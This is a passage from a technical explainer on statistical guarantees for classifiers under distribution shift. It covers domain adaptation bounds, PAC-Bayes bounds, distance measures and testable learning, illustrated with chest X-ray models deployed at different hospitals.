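*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) offers some support for the claim about images. Its test detected no difference in how groups of people labelled the same small photographs. The test did detect when 10% of the labels were deliberately corrupted, but the paper treats the negative result as a limit on the test's sensitivity and does not claim that the groups label identically.

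Chest X-ray labels are less consistent than labels for everyday photographs, as the looser rule at Mount Sinai shows. Most people agree on what they see in a photograph, but a medical label also depends on how a radiologist words a report and how software interprets it.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies four of eight prediction tasks on business data as having changes in both the inputs and their relation to the labels. This is weak evidence, because the classification seems to rest on changes in accuracy. Accuracy on the four tasks rose by between 7.6 and 63.4 percentage points, and the paper notes that accuracy can rise simply because common classes become more common.

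These sources don't give a general rate at which the relation changes, and even if they did, a hospital without labels couldn't assume the rate applied to it.

### Can background knowledge replace the labels?

Ben-David and colleagues did not estimate λ in their experiment on Amazon reviews, but argued that it was small enough to ignore. Reviews of books and kitchen equipment use different vocabularies, but a single classifier could probably do well on both by giving positive words a high positive weight and negative words a high negative weight. The labels also followed the same rule for every product, with one or two stars counting as negative and four or five as positive.

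This argument is reasonable, and anyone who reads reviews can judge it. It has exceptions. For example, "predictable" is a complaint about a novel but could be praise for an oven, and a linear classifier must give the word the same weight in both kinds of review. A few such words would increase λ somewhat but not make it large.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues think that domain adaptation should rely on assumptions an expert in the field can judge, and that very few assumptions in use both meet this standard and support a guarantee. For X-rays, a radiologist could rule out reversed labels, since signs of pneumonia don't indicate health at another hospital. Ruling out a looser labelling rule is harder, but an auditor could compare the two hospitals' written labelling instructions. That comparison would have exposed the difference at Mount Sinai, but it wouldn't have shown how many labels were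 affected, so it couldn't have provided the value of λ that the bound requires.

An expert's opinion about labels is not enough to estimate λ, which also depends on the hypothesis class. Even if two hospitals label images by the same rule, λ will be large if no classifier in the class can follow that rule. λ can also be small when the hospitals use different rules, because a rich class might contain a classifier that identifies which hospital an image came from and applies that hospital's rule. But the discrepancy for such a class is probably close to 1, so the bound would be little use even if an expert were right that λ is small.

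## What numbers do the bounds and distances give on real data?

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues compared their theory with measured errors on the Amazon reviews described earlier. They used clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products, such as books and DVDs, as the sources.

In this experiment the learner had some labelled target reviews as well as labelled source reviews. It minimised a weighted average of its error rates on the two, with weight α on the target reviews and 1 − α on the source reviews. If there are m labelled reviews in total and a share β of them come from the target, the theory suggests choosing the α that minimises

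√( (1,601/m) × ( α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β) ) ) + (1 − α) × ζ

Here 1,601 is the VC dimension of the linear classifiers, and ζ is the H-divergence estimated by a linear domain classifier. The square root accounts for the limited number of labelled reviews, and the last term for the distance between the products. Raising α makes the distance matter less but also makes the learner depend on a smaller set of reviews.

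The expression is not a valid bound. It omits λ, the margin for the distance, a logarithmic factor and the error of the best target classifier, and its estimate of the distance can only be too low. All of these shortcuts make the result smaller, yet for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip. Each product had 1,600 labelled reviews, so with one source product and no target labels, the square root adds about 1.

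Ben-David and colleagues were interested only in the shape of the curve, and the expression changed with α in much the same way as the measured error. Both curves were roughly convex, and the α that minimised the expression also gave a low test error. Errors were higher for more distant products, and more labelled target reviews raised the best α.

That is useful to a developer choosing α, who only has to compare the expression at different values of α, so terms that are the same at every α don't affect the choice. But an auditor needs to know the actual height of the curve, which depends on every omitted term.

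### Which published bounds can anyone calculate?

Breitholtz and Johansson looked for bounds that could serve as guarantees for neural networks and listed 25, published between 2007 and 2021. Twenty-two contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, even under covariate shift and overlap. None of the 25 papers calculated the value of its whole bound. Some calculated parts, but generally for simpler models than neural networks.

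They also judged 16 of the 25 too hard to compute for neural networks, often because the distance requires a search over the whole hypothesis class. Only three bounds required no target labels. One uses a family of distances that includes maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the other two use ratios between the target and source densities.

For two of these three bounds, the margin for sampling error depends on measures of the hypothesis class's richness that nobody can compute for neural networks, and using the VC dimension instead usually makes the margin too wide. The third bound, published by Germain and colleagues in 2016, uses a different method, PAC-Bayes, so Breitholtz and Johansson adapted the other two to use it.

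### How PAC-Bayes bounds work

The bounds in earlier sections hold for every classifier in the class at once. A PAC-Bayes bound instead limits the average error of classifiers drawn at random from the posterior, a distribution produced by training. The developer chooses another distribution, the prior, without looking at the data used to calculate the bound. The margin depends on how far the posterior is from the prior.

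When source and target are the same, the version that Breitholtz and Johansson use is

average true error ≤ (1/γ) × average sample error + ( KL + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m )

Here m is the number of examples, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. A developer who tries several values of γ has to divide δ by the number of tries, but this has little effect on the bound because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

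For neural networks, each distribution usually consists of one set of weights plus random noise. If the noise has the same variance in both, KL is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by twice that variance. More noise therefore reduces KL, but too much noise makes the networks less accurate.

Breitholtz and Johansson extend the bound to a new distribution by applying it to the importance-weighted source error. The original theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, so they divide the weighted loss by the largest weight, W, apply the theorem, and multiply the result by W. This leaves the weighted error unchanged but makes the margin W times as large.

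In a hypothetical example, a model has a weighted error of 0.10 on 100,000 source examples. The bounds below hold with 95% confidence and use the best γ in each case.

| KL | No shift (W = 1) | Largest weight of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 1.29 |
| 50,000 | 1.19 | 11.2 |

With a KL of 5,000, a shift makes the otherwise useful bound vacuous, even though the model's error is the same. Breitholtz and Johansson call such bounds multiplicative, because the shift multiplies the sampling margin. Additive bounds, such as Ben-David's, add the shift to the margin instead.

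### Choosing a better prior

Training usually moves a network's weights far from their random starting values, so a prior centred on those values gives a large KL divergence and a vacuous bound. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced the KL divergence by using part of the data to choose the prior, following a method Dziugaite and colleagues developed for ordinary learning.

They first trained a network for one pass through a random part of the source data, often 30%, and used the resulting weights as the centre of the prior. They then continued training on all of the source data and used the final weights as the centre of the posterior. Because the prior was already partly trained, the posterior was much closer to it.

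They calculated the bound only on source examples they had not used to choose the prior. This keeps the bound valid for much the same reason that a held-out test is valid, but using more data for the prior leaves less for the bound. In their tests, using some data for the prior gave better bounds than using none, but the bounds got worse again when the share was large.

### Two tasks that suit the theory

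Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap were certain to hold. They reasoned that bounds that were vacuous on these tasks would probably be vacuous in harder settings too.

In the first task, the model had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The images were plain handwritten digits and digits laid over patches of photographs. The source contained eleven twelfths of the plain zeros and one twelfth of the photographic zeros. The fraction of photographic images placed in the source rose by a twelfth with each digit, reaching ten twelfths for nines, and all remaining images went to the target. Photographic zeros were therefore 11 times as common in the target as in the source, and this ratio was the largest weight.

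The second task used chest X-rays. The source combined a Stanford collection with a fifth of the NIH collection, for a total of 246,072 images. The target was the other 89,696 NIH images. NIH images made up about 9% of the source and all of the target, so the largest weight was again about 11. The model had to identify images with no finding. Most tests used X-rays shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

Breitholtz and Johansson trained a small convolutional network, a fully connected network with about a million weights, and ResNet50, a much larger image network. They compared four PAC-Bayes bounds, two from earlier work by Germain and colleagues and two of their own.

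Germain and colleagues derive their bounds by considering two classifiers drawn at random from the posterior. The average error equals the probability that both are wrong plus half the probability that they disagree, because exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree. Unlabelled target inputs are enough to measure the disagreement, but not how often both are wrong.

| Bound | How it allows for the shift | What it requires |
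|---|---|---|
| Additive (2013) | Adds half the change in disagreement, plus the change in how often both classifiers are wrong | Target labels |
| Multiplicative (2016) | Takes half the disagreement on target inputs, and adds W times how often both classifiers are wrong on source inputs | Covariate shift, overlap and W |
| Importance-weighted | Weights each source mistake by how much more common its input is in the target | Covariate shift, overlap and every weight |
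| MMD | Adds the MMD between source and target inputs to the source error | Covariate shift and a sufficiently smooth expected loss |

### What the bounds came to

All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks without data-dependent priors. Adding these priors brought some of the bounds below 1. Breitholtz and Johansson plot the values instead of listing them and mark the region between 0.5 and 1 separately, because random guessing would do about as well as a bound in that region guarantees.

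The additive bound was the tightest overall, but nobody could calculate it in a real deployment. Breitholtz and Johansson needed target labels to calculate one of its terms, the change in how often both classifiers are wrong. They warn that this term can make up a large part of the bound when the KL divergence is small, which is what a good prior is meant to achieve.

The importance-weighted bound was almost as tight, and it was the tightest bound that required no target labels. It was generally smaller than the multiplicative bound, which multiplies every shared mistake by the largest weight, however rare the input is in the target. For example, suppose both classifiers are wrong on 2% of source inputs, all of a kind that never occurs in the target. These mistakes add 0.22 to the multiplicative bound but nothing to the importance-weighted bound, which gives them a weight of 0.

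The distance dominated the MMD bound early in training. This distance depends only on the images, so a better model can't reduce it. The bound also assumes, in effect, that the expected loss has a norm of at most 1 in the kernel space, and no test can confirm this from source data when there is no overlap.

Breitholtz and Johansson also checked whether the bounds could help a developer make choices during training. Because KL kept growing as training continued, the bounds were usually smallest at a different point from the target error, which made them a poor guide to when to stop. Breitholtz and Johansson also found that the bounds tended to be lower for kinds of network that performed better, but they consider that evidence inconclusive.

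### What the best bound assumed

The importance-weighted result depends on knowing the exact weights. Breitholtz and Johansson knew them because they had mixed the datasets themselves. An auditor would have to estimate the weights from samples, and Breitholtz and Johansson note that even small errors in them could greatly affect the bound.

In the X-ray task, the correct weights are also unusually simple. Stanford images have a weight of 0 because none appear in the target, and NIH images have a weight of about 11. The weighted source error is therefore the error on the 22,424 NIH images in the source, which are a labeled random sample of the target distribution. If a developer had kept them out of training, an ordinary test on them would have had a Hoeffding margin of about 0.008, and the auditor wouldn't have needed a domain adaptation bound.

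A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere has no such sample, and the weights can be far larger. A weight of 1,800, as between NIH and Mount Sinai, would give a bound of about 3.9 even with the smallest KL in the hypothetical table.

Breitholtz and Johansson mention a realistic case where overlap holds by definition, in which the target is a subgroup of the source population, such as the women among all patients. If half of the source patients are women, the largest weight is only 2. In such a case, the source data already include labelled examples from the target group, as in the X-ray task, so the developer could test the model on them directly.

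The guarantee also covers a random classifier, not a single model. To use it as stated, a hospital would have to draw new network weights from the posterior for each patient. The average error of these networks doesn't limit the error of any particular one, including the one at the centre of the posterior. A hospital could instead take a majority vote over the whole posterior. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the networks are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the average, and a guarantee of 0.2 becomes one of 0.4.

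Calculating the bounds also takes a lot of computation. Breitholtz and Johansson sampled five pairs of classifiers for each of five random seeds, so each choice of prior required at least 50 predictions per data point.

### Can distances predict how far accuracy will fall?

A distance that is too loose to give a guarantee might still be a helpful warning. If accuracy usually falls further when the distance is larger, a developer could learn the relationship from past shifts and apply it to new ones.

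In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested whether distance can predict accuracy, using networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They altered photographs, for instance by blurring them, and measured the distance from the originals and the drop in accuracy. They fitted a straight line to these results and used it to predict accuracy on new collections of images, which included newly gathered photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

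The distances predicted accuracy well when the new images had other artificial alterations. Assuming that accuracy would not change gave an average prediction error of 33 percentage points. The Fréchet distance, which here compares the internal features that a network computes for two sets of images, reduced this to 3.9 points. All the other methods also reduced the error substantially.

The same approach did much worse on the new collections, where predicting no change gave an average error of 23 points. Measures based on a domain classifier did not significantly improve on that. MMD had an average error of about 10 points. But using the network's average confidence as the prediction gave an error of 9.2 points, without measuring any distance or fitting a line.

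The best method compared the network's average confidence on the original photographs and on the new images. A fall in confidence from 0.80 to 0.65, for example, suggested that accuracy had dropped by about 15 points, an estimate the fitted line could then adjust. The method's average error was about 5 points. It helped less for networks whose training included artificial alterations, and for one of these it did worse than average confidence alone.

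The 5-point error is an average, so individual errors can be larger. Guillory and colleagues also tested a collection of unaltered photographs that other researchers had chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Accuracy fell by an average of 87 points, so average accuracy was at most 13%. The best method's predictions were off by an average of 39 points, almost all of which must have come from overestimating accuracy. Fitting the line to the other new collections instead of the artificial alterations reduced the error to 29 points. An auditor who had set a safety margin using the more ordinary collections would have badly misjudged the networks' accuracy on these images.

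### Does the best distance depend on the task?

*Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 measures on 130 moves between types of text, including news, emails, weblogs and product reviews. The paper used DistilBERT, a compact language model, for three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names of people and places, and judging whether reviews are positive. It then calculated the correlation between each measure and the drop in performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure tracked the drop perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The table gives five of the measures.

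| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Review sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Difference in word frequencies (Jensen-Shannon) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| MMD (one of four kernels) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

None of the 12 measures was best for every task. The domain classifier had the highest correlation for parts of speech, and the MMD in the table had the highest for names. For sentiment, the best measures were simple comparisons of word frequencies, which don't use a neural network. Researchers widely use cosine distance, but it was close to useless for two of the three tasks.

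These correlations are high enough to be of some use, but a linear correlation of 0.48 accounts for about 23% of the variation in performance drops, and 0.71 accounts for about half. A developer wouldn't know which measure to trust on a new task without labelled data from several domains. The choice of kernel alone changed the correlation for MMD on names from 0.22 to 0.50.

Kashyap and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty comes from treating each dataset as a separate domain. When they checked how well the texts clustered by dataset, many texts were at least as close to another dataset as to their own. They warn that differences in label frequency could also affect the results.

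### Does the whole bound predict better than the source error?

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested the terms of the Ben-David bounds on about 12,000 image networks, each with between 386,000 and 25 million parameters. One of the three datasets contained handwritten digits rotated by different angles, and the other two contained images from different collections or in different styles. For each set of training domains, they trained 100 networks with different settings, such as the learning rate, and tested them on a domain not used in training.

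They tested whether the bounds ranked the networks correctly on each new domain, using Spearman's rank correlation averaged over the domains. This correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

The source error alone had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the target error. Adding an estimate of the HΔH-divergence, as the bound does, reduced the correlation to about 0.15, and using the simpler H-divergence instead reduced it to 0.03. The source error alone was therefore a much better guide to which network would do best than the measurable part of the bound.

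Including λ raised the correlation to about 0.5 for the HΔH-divergence and 0.22 for the H-divergence. Vedantam and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, because λ is calculated from target labels. Tighter bounds didn't necessarily rank networks better. One version of the bound was close to the true error on the rotated digits, but its correlation there was 0.42, compared with 0.57 on one of the other datasets.

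When the bounds were loose, it was usually because of the distance, not λ. The networks had learned features from which a single classifier could do well on both source and target, but a domain classifier could still easily tell the two apart. A difference between domains can be easy to detect without affecting the model's answers, as with the letter printed in the corner of X-rays.

Measures with no supporting theorem often did better. The average entropy of a network's predictions on target inputs, which measures their uncertainty, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with target error. It beat source error overall only because of the rotated digits, where its correlation was 0.85 and source error's was 0.74. Source error predicted target error better on the other two datasets.

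Vedantam and colleagues also tried combining each measure with the source error in a weighted sum, with both weights fitted. With one pair of weights for all domains, adding MMD reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.56. With separate weights for each domain, adding MMD raised it to 0.83. This suggests that distances contain useful information, but that how to weight it changes from one domain to another. Finding the right weights for a new domain would require measuring the target errors of several networks there, which requires target labels.

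### Ranking a shift and certifying a model

These studies of distance and accuracy date from 2020 and 2021. Their networks are small compared with current large language models, which also train on far more varied data, so the correlations may be stronger or weaker in those models. Whatever the model's size, predicting a ranking doesn't guarantee an error rate.

Suppose a company has installed a model at ten hospitals and can afford to label images from only three. If larger distances have usually gone with larger drops in accuracy in past deployments, it makes sense to start with the three hospitals whose data are furthest from the training data. Given the correlations that Kashyap and colleagues found, this would often be better than choosing at random. If the ranking is wrong, the company may pick the wrong hospitals, but it still learns the true error at the ones it checked.

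A regulator deciding whether to approve the model at the fourth hospital needs an upper limit on the error there, which the distances would not provide even if they ranked hospitals perfectly by error. If three hospitals have distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their errors could be 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, or 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60. The distances rank the hospitals correctly in both cases, but the model would be safe to approve at all three only in the first. Data from other hospitals could suggest which case is more likely, but a change in how a hospital labels its images would not affect the distance.

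## Can the shift be tested for one fixed classifier, with proof?

In the cut-off example, the discrepancy distance was 0.5 because of pairs of classifiers that nobody would deploy. An auditor usually has one model, h, to check, so one member of each pair can be fixed as h. The other member stands for the correct labelling rule, and the source labels rule out many candidates for it. If h has a source error of 0.05, a classifier that disagrees with h on half of the source inputs can't be the correct rule.

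Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the set of remaining candidates a neighbourhood, N, and define the localised discrepancy as

disc_N(h) = the largest value, over f in N, of ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(h, f)

This is the largest rise, from source to target, in how often h disagrees with a candidate. The formula has no absolute value, because a fall in disagreement can't make the model worse. If some classifier in N gives the correct labels at both hospitals, the model's error is its rate of disagreement with that classifier, so

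ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + disc_N(h)

In the original example, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1, and the model's cut-off is 0.75. The model's source error is 0.05, so the correct cut-off must lie within 0.05 of 0.75. The true target error is 0.10.

| Classifiers compared | Largest change in disagreement | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of cut-offs | 0.5 | 0.55 |
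| The model and any other cut-off | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| The model and cut-offs from 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last bound equals the true error, but in practice the auditor has to estimate the source error. An auditor who measured 0.05 on 10,000 held-out examples could be 95% confident only that the source error was below about 0.062. The neighbourhood would then have to be slightly wider, and the bound would be about 0.125, not counting the margin for the deployment sample.

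Localising also distinguishes two situations in which the ordinary discrepancy is the same. If we reverse the example, so that source inputs lie between 0.5 and 1 and target inputs between 0 and 1, the ordinary discrepancy is still 0.5. For a model with a cut-off of 0.75 when the correct cut-off is 0.70, the localised discrepancy is 0, because every nearby candidate disagrees with the model less often on target inputs than on source inputs. For a model with a cut-off of 0.5 that makes no mistakes on the source, the localised discrepancy is 0.5, because any cut-off from 0 to 0.5 would fit the source labels equally well.

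The bound of 0.10 fails if the candidates do not include the correct target rule. Under the looser target rule from earlier, with a cut-off of 0.60, the model's true target error is 0.30. Adding the joint error of the best classifier within the neighbourhood corrects the bound. That classifier has a cut-off of 0.70 and a joint error of 0.20, so the bound rises to 0.30. Over the whole class, the joint error λ was only 0.10. A smaller neighbourhood therefore lowers the part of the bound that an auditor can measure, but it can raise the part that requires target labels.

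In 2019, Kuroki and colleagues introduced source-guided discrepancy, which fixes one classifier, the best one for the source. Zhang and colleagues instead fixed the deployed model and replaced the count of disagreements with a margin loss, which also penalises answers close to the boundary. Acuna and colleagues later built similar measures from f-divergences, a family that includes total variation. Fixing one classifier is not always enough. It barely reduced the estimated distance when Lee and colleagues tested a neural network on identical collections of digits. A 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues also narrowed the set of candidate classifiers, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that it gave no polynomial-time algorithm.

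### Accepting or rejecting a deployment sample

In 2023, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan defined testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, which requires such an algorithm. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It then either rejects the target sample or accepts it and returns a classifier. In the simplest version, one unknown classifier in the class gives the correct labels in both settings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must meet two conditions:

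- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Soundness must hold for every possible distribution of target inputs. A learner that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so the definition also requires completeness.

The learner rarely rejects when the inputs haven't changed, so a rejection is evidence that they have, but not that the model has become worse. If the new hospital prints a letter in the corner of every image, the definition allows a TDS learner to reject even if the letter doesn't affect the model's predictions.

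An acceptance can also be wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues set δ to 0.1 by default. If a company ran such a test at 100 hospitals where the model's error was too high, the test could wrongly accept about ten of them. Repeating the test on fresh samples and taking a majority vote reduces δ quickly, since the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Anyone who can test the localised discrepancy can build a TDS learner by training a classifier, running the test and accepting if the discrepancy is small. It is hard to choose a neighbourhood small enough to test quickly but large enough to guarantee that it contains the correct rule.

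### Counting inputs near the boundary

For a single cut-off, the test can be done by counting inputs. If the correct cut-off is within 0.05 of the model's, all of the model's mistakes lie between 0.70 and 0.80. The share of deployment inputs in that range is therefore an upper limit on the target error, whatever the target distribution is. In the example the share is 20%, so the limit is 0.20. This is looser than 0.10 because it counts inputs on both sides of the cut-off.

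Chandrasekaran and colleagues extend this to intersections of halfspaces, which are classifiers that answer "yes" only when k linear conditions all hold. For example, a model might flag a patient when three different weighted sums of test results each exceed a limit. They assume that the source inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, meaning that the measurements are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They also assume that the correct rule has the same form as the model and gives neither answer too rarely on source inputs.

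The proof shows that if the model and the correct rule almost always agree on source inputs, they can disagree only near the model's boundary or far from the centre of the data. If they disagreed at any other point, the model would give the same answer throughout a small ball around that point. Because the region where all the conditions hold is convex, the correct rule would give the opposite answer on a substantial part of the ball. Every such ball has some probability under the Gaussian distribution, so the two would disagree on source inputs more often than assumed.

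The test then has three steps:

1. Calculate the average product of every pair of measurements over the deployment inputs, and reject if the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table is too high. This ensures that few inputs lie far from the centre.
2. For each of the model's k conditions, find the share of deployment inputs within a distance r of its limit, and reject if any share exceeds 3Cr. Here C is the highest density that the test allows along any direction.
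3. Otherwise, accept.

For a standard Gaussian, C is about 0.4. If r is 0.01, the test allows up to 1.2% of inputs near each limit, while the source distribution has at most 0.8% there. With five conditions, at most 6% of the deployment sample can lie near the boundary.

The test takes time polynomial in k, 1/ε and the number of measurements, d. It accepts many distributions very unlike the source, including some with several peaks or heavy tails, as long as they are not too concentrated along any direction and their fourth moments are limited. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call such a test universal. It can accept the images with the printed letter if the letter doesn't make them fail the check for extreme inputs.

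The difficulty is in training, because the model must agree with the correct rule almost perfectly on source inputs. If only two directions in the data matter, a ball of radius 0.1 at a distance of 2 from the centre contains about 7 in 10,000 source inputs. The model would have to classify about 4,400 held-out examples without a mistake for an auditor to be 95% confident that its source error was below that level. With five directions, the ball contains about 7 in 100 million source inputs, and the number of examples needed rises to about 42 million. The real requirement is stricter, because the correct rule might differ from the model on only part of the ball.

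The training time for the universal version grows as e^(k⁵/ε), up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1, two conditions (k = 2) and an ε of 0.1 would give about 10¹³⁹. The guarantee also allows very few wrong or inconsistent labels, since the joint error λ can be no more than roughly e^(−k/ε), which would be about two in a billion for the same values.

### Matching averages

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' other main test tolerates much more noise, and it works for any deployed model, including a neural network. Here the answers of h and f are written as +1 and −1. Their rate of disagreement depends on the average of their product:

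ε_T(h, f) = ½ × ( 1 − E_T[h(x)·f(x)] )

Suppose the correct rule flags a patient who has both a fever and a cough. If x₁ and x₂ equal +1 when the symptom is present and −1 when it is absent, the rule is

f(x) = ½ × ( x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ − 1 )

The average of h·f is then a combination of the averages of h, h·x₁, h·x₂ and h·x₁x₂. These four averages are Chow parameters, which are averages of a classifier's answer multiplied by a single measurement or by the product of a small group of measurements. Anyone who can run the model can calculate them without labels. If each of the four differs by at most 0.01 between source and target, the rate at which h and f disagree changes by at most 0.01.

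Most classifiers are not exactly equal to a polynomial. A linear classifier jumps from −1 to +1, which no polynomial in continuous measurements can do. The proof therefore uses two *sandwiching polynomials*. One is never above f, the other is never below it, and the average gap between them on source inputs is at most ε. The upper polynomial, p_up, stands in for f, and the gap between it and the lower one, p_down, limits the mistake this makes:

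E_T[h·f] ≥ E_T[h·p_up] − E_T[p_up − p_down]

If the Chow parameters match, the first average on the right is nearly the same for source and target. The second average depends only on averages of the measurements and their products, so if those match too, the gap is also small on the target. The test calculates both kinds of average for every product of up to ℓ measurements, where ℓ is the degree of the polynomials. It accepts only if every average is close enough to its source value.

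An auditor doesn't need to know the polynomials for the correct rule, only that every classifier in the comparison class has a pair with degree at most ℓ and coefficients below a known limit. A finite list of averages can then cover infinitely many classifiers, without a search that might miss the worst one. The products of measurements can also reveal changes that a linear domain classifier barely detects. In the earlier example, the two measurements always had opposite signs at the source hospital and always had the same sign at the target hospital, so the average of x₁x₂ is negative at the source and positive at the target.

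If the test accepts, the target error satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + λ + ε

This is the Ben-David bound with the discrepancy replaced by a small number that the auditor chooses. The neighbourhood is the whole comparison class, so the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about how close the model is to the correct rule. But λ is defined over the comparison class, not the class of deployed models. If the model is a neural network that classifies X-rays and the comparison class contains only linear functions of the pixels, λ will probably be large, because no linear function classifies X-rays well.

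With 1,600 measurements, the list of averages covers about 1.3 million products of degree 2 or less, and about 275 billion of degree 4 or less. The published analysis also requires each average to match very closely, to within about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for degree 2, coefficients of at most 1 and an ε of 0.1. With fewer than about 10²⁷ inputs, random variation alone would usually exceed that tolerance. A more careful analysis of a particular class can be far less demanding, as the example of fever and cough shows.

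*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives the running time for linear classifiers. The table compares it with results from Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors, and the last column shows how large λ can be while keeping the final error near ε.

| Comparison class | Source inputs | Time to test | Largest λ |
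|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | Gaussian, or independent fair coin flips | d^Õ(1/ε²) | About ε |
| Signs of degree-2 polynomials | Gaussian, or independent fair coin flips | d^Õ(1/ε⁹) | About ε |
| Convex regions that depend on k directions | Gaussian | Polynomial in d, times (k/ε)^O(k) | 0 |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian | Polynomial in d, k and 1/ε | e^(−Õ(k/ε)) |

For any fixed ε, all of these times are polynomial in the number of measurements, which theorists usually call efficient. But 1/ε² and 1/ε⁹ appear in the exponents, and at an ε of 0.1 they equal 100 and a billion.

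The assumption about source inputs can be partly checked. If the low-degree averages of the source data match a Gaussian's, the gap between the sandwiching polynomials must also be small on the source data. X-ray pixels would fail this check because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The boundary test needs more than matching averages, because its proof requires some source inputs in every small ball near the centre.

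Later work extends the list of classes and distributions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for a broad range of regression problems, where the model predicts a quantity. One learns networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units in fully polynomial time, provided the source inputs are bounded and their tails are not too heavy. This condition differs from a Gaussian assumption, since Gaussian inputs are unbounded. By contrast, networks used for chest X-rays typically have dozens of layers.

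### Letting a second party run the test

Chandrasekaran and colleagues separate training from testing, partly because users of a large model may have far less computing power than its developer. For example, a developer can spend months training a classifier and then give it to a hospital, which runs the test on its own patients' data.

To run the matching test, the hospital must be able to run the model, and it needs a sample of its own inputs and either the source averages or the source inputs to calculate them from. It needs source labels only to check the source error. The boundary test also requires the formula for each of the model's conditions, so the hospital can't use it on a model it can only query.

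These tests avoid the main problem with domain classifiers, which is that an auditor can't tell whether a search found no difference because none exists or because the search was poor. Anyone with the same inputs can recalculate the averages and must reach the same verdict. A developer could still cheat by supplying false source averages or choosing deployment inputs that pass. An auditor who draws the deployment sample and has access to the source data can prevent both.

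Computing the discrepancy is hard for arbitrary pairs of distributions, but this does not rule out these tests, because here the source distribution has a known, convenient form.

### Rejecting inputs one at a time

Rejecting all of a hospital's images is wasteful if only a few are unusual. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues defined *PQ learning*, in which the learner returns a classifier and a selector that decides which inputs the classifier should handle. The selector may reject at most a fraction ε of source inputs. On target inputs, the probability that the selector accepts an input and the classifier gets it wrong must also be at most ε. A hospital could send the rejected images to a radiologist.

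There is no general limit on how many target inputs the selector rejects. At a hospital whose images all look different from the source images, it might reject everything. The error rate among accepted inputs can also be much higher than ε. If ε is 0.02 and the selector accepts half of the target inputs, up to 4% of the accepted ones could be misclassified, and if it accepts only 2% of the target inputs, all of the accepted ones could be misclassified.

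A PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner by measuring how many target inputs its selector rejects. If the selector rejects 3% and ε is 0.02, the classifier's error on all target inputs is at most 0.05, ignoring sampling error. If the selector rejects too many, the TDS learner rejects the whole sample.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse, that any efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner when nothing is assumed about the source distribution. If the TDS learner accepts, the selector accepts every input. If it rejects, it has distinguished a sample of m target inputs from a sample of m source inputs. When the source inputs are replaced with target inputs one at a time, at least one replacement must therefore change the probability of rejection by roughly 1/m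 or more. This gives a weak way to tell a single source input from a single target input.

The proof uses this weak signal to divide the inputs into regions and reruns the TDS learner in each one. It repeats this until every region either passes the test or consists almost entirely of inputs from one of the two distributions. The selector rejects regions that are almost entirely target inputs.

This equivalence explains why the tests above need assumptions about the source. Earlier work had shown that PQ learning is hard for several basic classes, so TDS learning is hard for them too. An efficient TDS learner for linear classifiers that worked for every source distribution would also give an efficient way to learn rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or E and F", which is a long-standing open problem.

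Klivans and colleagues also avoid the difficulty by letting the learner query the correct label of any input before receiving the deployment data. It can then learn linear classifiers efficiently without assumptions about either distribution. The queries locate the correct boundary closely enough that inputs far from it are certain to get the right label. The algorithm then transforms the remaining inputs so that many of them are also far from the boundary, and repeats the process. For X-rays, the queries might require radiologists to read artificial images, and their answers would have to follow the labelling rule used in deployment.

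The other way to avoid this difficulty is to make assumptions about the source distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a PQ learner for classes with low-degree sandwiching polynomials. The result also implies a *tolerant* TDS learner, which must accept when the target differs only slightly from the source. An ordinary TDS learner may reject whenever the two distributions differ, and distributions from different hospitals always do, at least slightly.

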